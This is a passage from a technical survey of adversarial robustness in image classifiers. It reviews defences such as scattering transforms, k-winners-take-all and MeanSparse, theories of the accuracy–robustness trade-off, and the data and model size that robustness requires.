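Dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by κ gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. With a κ of 20 instead of 32, that radius is 1.6 times as large. The certificate uses the known projection as well as the votes, so this result doesn't contradict the limit of Blum and colleagues on smoothing. The ℓ∞ guarantee again applies to wave strengths rather than pixels.

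### Scattering transforms

A scattering transform is layered like a convolutional network, but its filters are fixed in advance instead of trained. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) uses wavelets, short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. The first layer applies the wavelets to the image, takes absolute values and averages them over a region. Averaging loses detail, so each later layer recovers some of it by repeating these steps on the previous layer's unaveraged absolute values.

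Bending a pen stroke slightly changes many pixels but hardly changes the averages. This stability to deformation helped Bruna and Mallat achieve the best results at the time on handwritten digits and textures.

The transform is also stable to small additive changes. If the wavelets are suitably scaled, filtering, taking absolute values and averaging never make a change larger, so the whole transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Orthogonal layers have the same constant, but they preserve distances, whereas averaging shrinks many of them. Averaging may therefore leave two classes close together, and a classifier then needs large weights to separate them, which also magnify an attack.

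This appears to happen on photographs. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), a linear classifier on scattering features reached only 17.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and a one-step attack still produced adversarial examples for it.

### Steep energy functions

Krotov and Hopfield changed the activation function instead of the filters, in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). Their network stores patterns ξ and gives each input x an energy,

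E(x) = −Σ F(ξ·x),

where F(z) is zⁿ for positive z and zero otherwise. As *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains, classifying an input in one step is equivalent to using a network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is the slope of F. This slope is proportional to zⁿ⁻¹.

A large n makes the best-matching pattern dominate. Suppose one pattern matches the input with strength 0.9 and forty others match with strength 0.6. For n = 2, the forty together contribute about 27 times as much as the best match. For n = 20, they contribute less than 2% as much. With a large n, the network behaves as if it were comparing the input with individual prototypes, somewhat like an RBF network, and many small changes add up less easily.

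*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) summarises two experiments. In the first, adjusting random noise until the network was extremely confident of a class produced a result in which people could recognise that class. In the second, networks with a large n resisted adversarial examples made for networks with a small n. Attacks built directly against the large-n networks still fooled them, so the experiments show resistance to transfer rather than robustness to an informed attacker.

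*Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) analyzes the recall of random patterns, not the classification of images. It gives an approximate formula for how many units an attacker must flip to stop a network from recalling a stored pattern. For a network with 500 units, 1,250 stored patterns and a starting point with 80% of the units correct, the formula gives about 28% of the units in each round.

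### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the values (3, 2.9) become (3, 0). If the second value rises to 3.1, the output jumps to (0, 3.1). The aim was to make these jumps so frequent that an attacker could not follow the gradient, which is deliberate gradient masking. The jumps also make the features less stable, since a change of 0.2 in one value moves the output by 4.3 in this example.

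The defence's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that changing an image by 0.1% could make the loss jump. They therefore averaged the gradient at each attack step over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

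The activation had made adversarial training almost useless. As in catastrophic overfitting, the attack used during training probably failed to find damaging changes.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, modifies a network that has already undergone adversarial training. It compares each feature's value a with the feature's mean μ over the training data:

- if |a − μ| is at most a threshold, it replaces a with μ;
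- otherwise, it leaves a unchanged.

If a feature has a mean of 2 and the threshold is 0.3, an attack that moves the feature from 2 to 2.2 leaves the output at 2. The researchers argue that such small deviations contribute little to clean accuracy but help attackers. However, the rule creates jumps in the output. Raising the feature from 2.29 to 2.31 moves the output from 2 to 2.31.

MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The gain disappeared in the leaderboard figures from RobustBench's stronger evaluation. The flat region around each mean may have caused some gradient masking, because the gradient there is zero.

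On ImageNet, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of the previous best model from 59.56% to 59.64%. The difference is four of the 5,000 images in RobustBench's test set, too few to count as an improvement.

### Later additions to robust networks

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents A3, a module that strengthens some activations and weakens others during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34-10 with A3 reached 86.65% clean accuracy and 50.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.93% and 49.18% for a rival module. In the *Robust Alignment* experiments, plain adversarial training gave the slightly shallower WideResNet-28-10 about 51% under AutoAttack, so A3's advantage in robustness may reflect a weak baseline.

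*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changes the last layer instead. Its classifier measures the distance from the features to each class's centre rather than computing a weighted sum. Wang argues that distances are less sensitive to small changes.

The distance itself cannot be the whole explanation. For features z and a fixed class centre c,

‖z − c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·c + ‖c‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest centre is the same as choosing the highest linear score, z·c − ½‖c‖². Any gain must therefore come from where the centres lie. On ImageNet, a plain distance classifier lowered one network's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

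Wang's full method combines each class's average over the dataset with an average over the current batch of images, sorted by an ordinary classifier's predictions. It raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. On 5,000 ImageNet images, it raised a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 58.5% to 60.5%.

Other researchers need to test these gains. The classifier's prediction for one image can depend on the other images in its batch, and the classifier's centres can jump when a prediction changes. Wang found that a version using only batch averages seemed robust because of gradient masking. The reported figures come from an attack that Wang designed to avoid this problem, along with Square Attack.

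MeanSparse and Wang's method both start from adversarially trained networks. A plausible reason is that ignoring small changes in a feature helps only if an attack changes it less than a real difference between classes does. In an ordinary network, an attacker can often change the features as much as a real change of class would, so a threshold large enough to erase the attack would also erase much of what distinguishes the classes. Adversarial training first reduces the attacker's effect on the features to small changes that a later step can remove.

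## Whether the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Almost every robust network described so far is less accurate on ordinary images than a comparable ordinary network. Limited training data, small models and imperfect training methods could all contribute to this loss. If these were the only causes, the loss would disappear with unlimited data, a large enough model and perfect training. Theorists have constructed data for which the loss would remain, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different. For other data, a single classifier can be both. Researchers disagree about which kind of data photographs resemble.

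### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, independently of the rest.

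Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong class, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Each weak feature then has mean −0.03y, so a classifier that averages them is right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature withstands any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that uses it alone is still 95% accurate.

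A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. After the attack, an input's weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Only the first feature still favours the true class, and it does so 95% of the time. Among unaltered inputs of the other class, the first feature has that same misleading value only 5% of the time, or one nineteenth as often. Whenever the classifier answers correctly on an attacked input, it would answer wrongly on an identical unaltered input of the other class. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times its clean error rate.

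With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves. More data or a larger model would not help, because even the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, is fragile here.

In this example, a robust classifier must lose about 5 points of clean accuracy, but it would not have to lose any if the first feature were always right. The theorem therefore shows that the data can force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but not how much accuracy must be lost on photographs. That depends on how well the best robust features predict the label.

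Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding weakly related pixels made it more accurate but less robust. They caution that with limited data, noise in the training set can also create brittle features like these.

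People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise photographs well and tiny changes do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image data do not force a choice between the two. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances that remained after they set aside a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

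| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Budget ε | Smaller distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

An attacker who can change each image by up to ε can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart. Every distance in the table is at least 3ε. The ε for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad groups of classes, is only a third of the usual 4/255, but the distances for that dataset are also more than twice the usual value.

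Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class the score

dist(x, class)/r,

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest possible member of the class, and choose the class with the lowest score. An unaltered input has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A change of size less than r moves each score by less than 1, so its own class keeps the lowest score. Huster and colleagues had used a similar construction for two classes.

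The proof requires the distance to every possible cat or dog, but Yang and colleagues measured only the distances between images in a dataset. If the rule uses only distances to the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can easily misclassify new photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separated samples do not prove that the underlying classes are separated.

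Samples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one of the 10,000 weak features. Even among 50,000 samples, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 4.4 apart, far more than twice the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues correctly object that its classes are not truly separated, since normal distributions extend without limit, but nobody could discover this by measuring distances between samples.

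A related method pairs examples of different classes that an attacker could make identical. Any classifier must get at least one of each pair wrong under attack, which gives a lower limit on robust error. As *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, such limits can apply even to a classifier with no errors on unaltered inputs. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that the limit is zero for standard datasets at the usual budgets, but these also come from finite samples.

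Their training experiments are better evidence that current methods lose more accuracy than necessary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. It could fit a robust boundary to the training images, but that boundary generalized poorly. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean test accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust test accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so dropout recovered only part of the loss.

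### How far the robust boundary moves

Classes that overlap need not force a large sacrifice either. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error at a budget ε. They considered two classes and allowed decision regions of any shape. Within any bounded part of the input space, they proved that the distance between the two classifiers' regions is at most

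- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners;
- Cε if it is smooth.

The distance is the furthest that any point in one classifier's region lies from the other's region, and the constant C does not depend on ε.

The earlier example of two classes on a line, centred at +3 and −3, shows the smooth case. An attack of size 1 moves the best threshold by 0.44, and an attack of size 0.1 moves it by 0.04. Clean error grows even more slowly than the threshold shift, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so changing how inputs there are classified adds few errors. Average clean error rises by 0.44 percentage points for the larger attack and 0.004 for the smaller one.

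The proof assumes that inputs occur everywhere, with no gaps between the classes, and that the probability densities are continuous. It also assumes that, moving away from the boundary, one class becomes more common than the other at no less than some fixed rate. Without this condition, the classes could be almost equally common across a wide region, and a tiny perturbation budget could move the boundary across it. Unlike the separated classes of Yang and colleagues, the classes here overlap at the boundary, so even the Bayes classifier makes errors.

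An earlier bound was proportional to ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, this factor is 0.998, so the bound barely shrinks with the budget. The new factors are 0.1 and 0.01, but the constant can still grow with the dimension, and in the smooth case it is proportional to d. At ε = 8/255, d·ε is about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is uninformative for CIFAR-10 at that budget unless the rest of the constant is very small.

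Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. It requires roughly ε^(−3d/2) examples if the boundary has corners and slightly more than ε^(−2d) if it is smooth. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples, ignoring constants. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, even the smaller of the two requirements is a number with about 6,900 digits. Fewer examples might be enough, because these numbers are sufficient rather than necessary and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the theorem offers no guarantee for real datasets.

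The theorem shows that the conflict fades as the budget shrinks, but not that it is small at any particular budget. The conflict also fades in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, although that task does not meet the theorem's assumptions because its first feature takes only two values. With a budget of 0.003 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features has 99.65% robust accuracy. The result of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers. More flexible models would therefore not avoid the conflict at the larger budget.

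### A fixed loss with unlimited data

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) calculated the loss at a fixed budget for transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Each transformer reads labelled examples of a new task and then classifies another input, without any change to its weights.

In each task, the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread. If the features vary independently, with means ±μᵢ and variances λᵢ, the most accurate classifier gives feature i the weight μᵢ/λᵢ. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the lowest possible robust error comes from the weights

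μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ),

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Adding τ matters most for features with a small variance.

The earlier example of two numerical features shows the size of the effect. The second feature is more accurate but easier to reverse, and the ℓ2 budget is again 0.2.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest clean error | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
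| Lowest robust error | 0.83 and 0.47 | 85.5% | 79.6% |

Kumano proved that adversarial training on infinitely many tasks, with infinitely many examples of each, leads a sufficiently deep linear transformer to the second kind of classifier. The transformer's clean error therefore stays above the minimum by a fixed amount. No classifier of any kind has a lower robust error on these tasks, so the extra clean error is not caused by the transformer's design.

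There is no loss if all the informative features have the same variance, since τ then shrinks every weight by the same factor and leaves the decisions unchanged. The loss also falls quickly when the budget is reduced, as the theorem of Morris and colleagues would suggest. In this example, it is only 0.03 percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.02.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. With finite data, these drops in clean accuracy could have causes other than the one in the theorem.

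### Rare errors close to most inputs

Other theorists have asked whether high dimension alone makes classifiers fragile. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018) trained networks on the concentric spheres that Garg and colleagues later used, with radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18, about an eighth of the usual distance between two random points on that sphere.

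They proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the function used in randomized smoothing. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. For n = 500, the height of a random point above it has a standard deviation of only 0.045. A cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface must therefore reach down to a height of about 0.10, close to most other points. Any other shape of the same area lies at least as close on average.

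Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles this distance, to 0.21. But a lower clean error still allows greater robustness, so the result does not describe a trade-off. It also places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier with unlimited data, using a network whose activation function squares its input. Garg and colleagues obtained a robust classifier for the same data from their graph.

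*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies similar geometry to noisy images. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from an error, although on CIFAR-10 the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This result is about untrained networks rather than data.

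Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the approach to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer, with a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

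Here U is the class's highest probability density, on a scale where a class spread evenly over all possible images has density 1. For such a class, the probability is already 99.97% at ε = 1.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. If a class of CIFAR-10 images used only half the range of each pixel value, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, compared with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same formula applies under an ℓ∞ limit, where it is even less useful because a budget of 1 already lets the attacker replace the whole image. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of fragility.

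Under their definition, a change also counts as adversarial even if it turns the image into a genuine member of another class. If two classes each filled half the space of possible images, even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples near the true boundary between them.

### Changing the definition of robust error

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trace part of the trade-off to the loss that adversarial training minimises. Suppose that an image has a 90% chance of being a cat, and a slightly different image has a 60% chance. Adversarial training compares the network's output on the second image with the label probabilities of the first, and the other way round. The network is therefore trained towards both 90% and 60% on each image, so even a network that gave the right probability everywhere would have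 a positive loss. As a result, the network learns probabilities that vary too little from image to image.

Their alternative, SCORE, still searches for the worst point within the budget but compares the network's output there with the true probabilities at that same point. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere then has zero loss. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 training examples, a network trained with SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained with the usual robust loss did not.

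Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot be computed directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if a proper distance D measures the difference between probabilities, then

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where R is the usual robust loss and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing R therefore helps at first. Once R falls below C, reducing it further pushes the lower limit on SCORE up, which they suggest as one explanation of robust overfitting.

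The redefinition matters less when evaluators count right and wrong answers. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget, in which case the old and new definitions of robust accuracy agree. This assumption fails in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where a typical attacked input of class +1 has a first feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. Among unaltered inputs with these values, class −1 is about 3.5 million times as common as class +1. The Bayes classifier is perfectly robust by definition if the correct answer is the most likely class for the altered input, but the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains if the correct answer is the class of the original input. People usually still see the original object in an attacked photograph, though some attacks within the standard budgets change what they see.

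Other definitions relax the requirement itself. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers that are allowed to change their answer on a small share of the inputs around an image. Adversarial examples are rare among nearby inputs, so a network could meet this standard and still fail against a deliberate attack. Requiring only that the answer never change would also be too weak. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would pass.

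Pang and colleagues replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in TRADES with squared error. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.73% to 61.04%. Much of the gain in clean accuracy depended on a lower weight β for the robustness term, since squared error with β = 6 gave only 86.64%. Clean accuracy was still about 6 points below that of RobustBench's ordinary network with the same architecture. Pang and colleagues expect a trade-off to persist in practice as long as training data are limited.

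## What robustness demands in training data and model size

Even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, a network trained for robustness can lose clean accuracy because it has too few training examples to find that classifier or too few parameters to represent it. Theorists have worked out how many examples and parameters robustness can require, and in some cases the numbers are enormous.

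### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that follow normal distributions in d dimensions, with centres θ and −θ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. A simple way to estimate θ is to multiply each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. A linear classifier then uses this average as its weights.

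A single example can give 99% clean accuracy if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). When σ is close to this limit, robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε takes more examples, and their number has to grow roughly in proportion to ε²√d, whatever the learning method.

For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, and let every entry of θ be 1 or −1. The averaging method then performs as follows.

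| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | About 0% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

With one training example, each weight is a true value of size 1 plus noise of size 5. On an ordinary input, this noise mostly cancels out, and the typical score is 10,000 on the correct side. An attacker can exploit every weight, including its noise, and shift the score by about 20,000. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise to 1.6 per weight and the attacker's shift to about 7,500.

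Other learning methods face the same obstacle. The training examples give a learner at best an estimate z of θ. An attacker can subtract z from new inputs of the first class and add it to those of the second, so the learner cannot tell the two classes apart. With few examples, z is small enough for this change to fit within the attacker's budget.

Experiments also show that robustness needs more data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, Schmidt and colleagues found that clean accuracy stopped rising with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. But their theoretical model explains why robust accuracy is low, not why clean accuracy would fall, because it uses the same average to classify both clean and perturbed inputs.

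### Correct extra examples that raise ordinary error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how clean accuracy can suffer too. They analysed noiseless linear regression, in which the label is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs. If several sets of weights fit the training data, the learner uses the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

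Their simplest example has three input features. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1). If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct label, also 1, the shortest weight vector that fits both is (½, ½, 1).

Suppose that test inputs have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 9 along the second. The extra example then raises the mean squared error from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5. It shows that the first two weights add up to 1, but not how to divide that total. The learner divides it equally, which creates a new error along the second direction, where test inputs vary most. This harm cannot occur if test inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training examples are varied enough to determine every weight.

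In another example, closer to adversarial training, the true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a smooth curve to a few points on it. Trained on those points alone, the learner produces a straight line that follows the staircase well. Adding perturbed copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each one, which makes it bend far away from the staircase elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) notes that training points on every step would solve the problem, and that these points need no human labels because the straight line can supply them.

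### Using unlabelled images

This idea leads to robust self-training, which has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

In the three-input example, the learner can tell from unlabelled data that the second direction varies most. It can then fit both training examples while keeping its predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the first model's. This gives the weights (0.9, 0.1, 1) and an error of 0.1, well below both earlier values. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, self-training never raises the ordinary error above the first model's. The robust error then equals the ordinary error.

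They added 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, to the CIFAR-10 training data. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s, and robust accuracy is measured against twenty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
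| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both kinds of network used the extra images, and the loss with TRADES fell from 11.2 points to 6.7. A shortage of data therefore explains a substantial part of the loss, but these results don't show whether more images would remove the rest. Wang and colleagues calculated in *Robust Alignment* that, in the Gaussian model, on the order of √d unlabelled examples are enough to close the gap between ordinary and robust learning.

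The effect of robust training on accuracy also depends on which changes to an image the network is trained to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. With self-training, it reached 95.8%.

### Enough data for a simple vision transformer

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a transformer loses almost no accuracy from adversarial training. The paper analyses a network with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. The images are artificial, and each consists of a few patches. One patch contains a signal of length s that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is s divided by the typical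 length of the noise in a patch.

If the attacker can change each patch by at most τ, the clean and robust errors after training are at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²) and exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/s)²),

where d is the dimension of a patch and C a constant. If τ is half of s, the second exponent is a quarter of the first, so a clean error bound of 10⁻⁸ becomes a robust error bound of 10⁻². Both errors are small even though the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

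The number of training images must be at least of order 1/SNR², so a signal half as strong requires four times as many images. Larger attacks require even more images. They also stop the attention layer from learning which patch matters, and the network then behaves like a linear model.

The theorem requires d to exceed roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, while a whole image has only 3,072. The result shows that attention does not in itself make a loss of accuracy unavoidable, but its conditions are far from those of real training.

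### Tasks on which simple classifiers have to choose

A network may also be unable to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a task in which the label is +1 or −1. Each input value equals the label with probability 0.51 and the opposite of the label with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each value by up to ½.

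A linear classifier that reads a single value is right 51% of the time, even under attack, because the attack cannot change the value's sign. A classifier that adds up 40,000 values is right 99.997% of the time without an attack. But the sum is typically only 800 on the correct side of zero, and an attacker can shift it by 20,000, so robust accuracy is zero. No linear classifier is both highly accurate and robust here. A slightly more complex classifier achieves both by rounding every value to +1 or −1 before adding, which undoes the attack completely.

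Schmidt and colleagues analysed almost the same data and found that rounding removes the need for extra training examples as well. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so the researchers replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values matter.

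In Nakkiran's second task, robustness requires an exponentially more complex classifier. The input contains a string of random bits and a small number that gives the label directly. An ordinary classifier reads the small number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the bits. The rule connecting the bits to the label is so irregular that computing it takes exponential time. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a rule is unlikely in nature, but a milder version of the task needs only a rule too complex for networks of a given size. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes the related argument that networks learn simple features first and ignore robust ones that are harder to fit.

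### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general relation between a model's size and its smoothness. Suppose that n training examples have d input values each, and that their labels contain noise with variance σ², meaning variation that the inputs cannot predict. Consider models with p adjustable parameters of limited size. If such a model has a mean squared training error below σ² by at least ε, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

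(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is a margin of error, not a perturbation budget. A training error below σ² means that the model has memorised some of the noise. Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters. By this law, fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions under which any function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the probability that the function's value differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 3,072, L = c = 1 and t = 0.1, this bound is less than one in two million. For random labels of +1 and −1, the argument is roughly as follows.

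1. Take one function, chosen before anyone sees the data. To fit the labels, it must be near 1 on about half the examples and near −1 on the rest. At least one of these values is far from its average, so the function takes that value with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The examples are independent, so the probability that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
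3. A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a grid of about exp(p) parameter settings approximates them all. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This probability is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², so L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

The law is close to the best possible, because a function described by n(d + 1) numbers can fit any labels smoothly. The function has a separate bump of the right height at each of the n training points, so it only needs to store each point's d coordinates and its label. Random points in high dimensions are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap.

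Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law can fail for three-layer networks if the weights may be arbitrarily large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that it holds for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations, however large the weights. With m hidden units and n training examples, the Lipschitz constant of such a network is at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit needs about one hidden unit per training example.

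### Predictions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives nd for the two datasets, and √(nd/p) for networks of two sizes.

| Dataset | n | d | nd | √(nd/p), 10 million parameters | √(nd/p), 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 139 | 14 |

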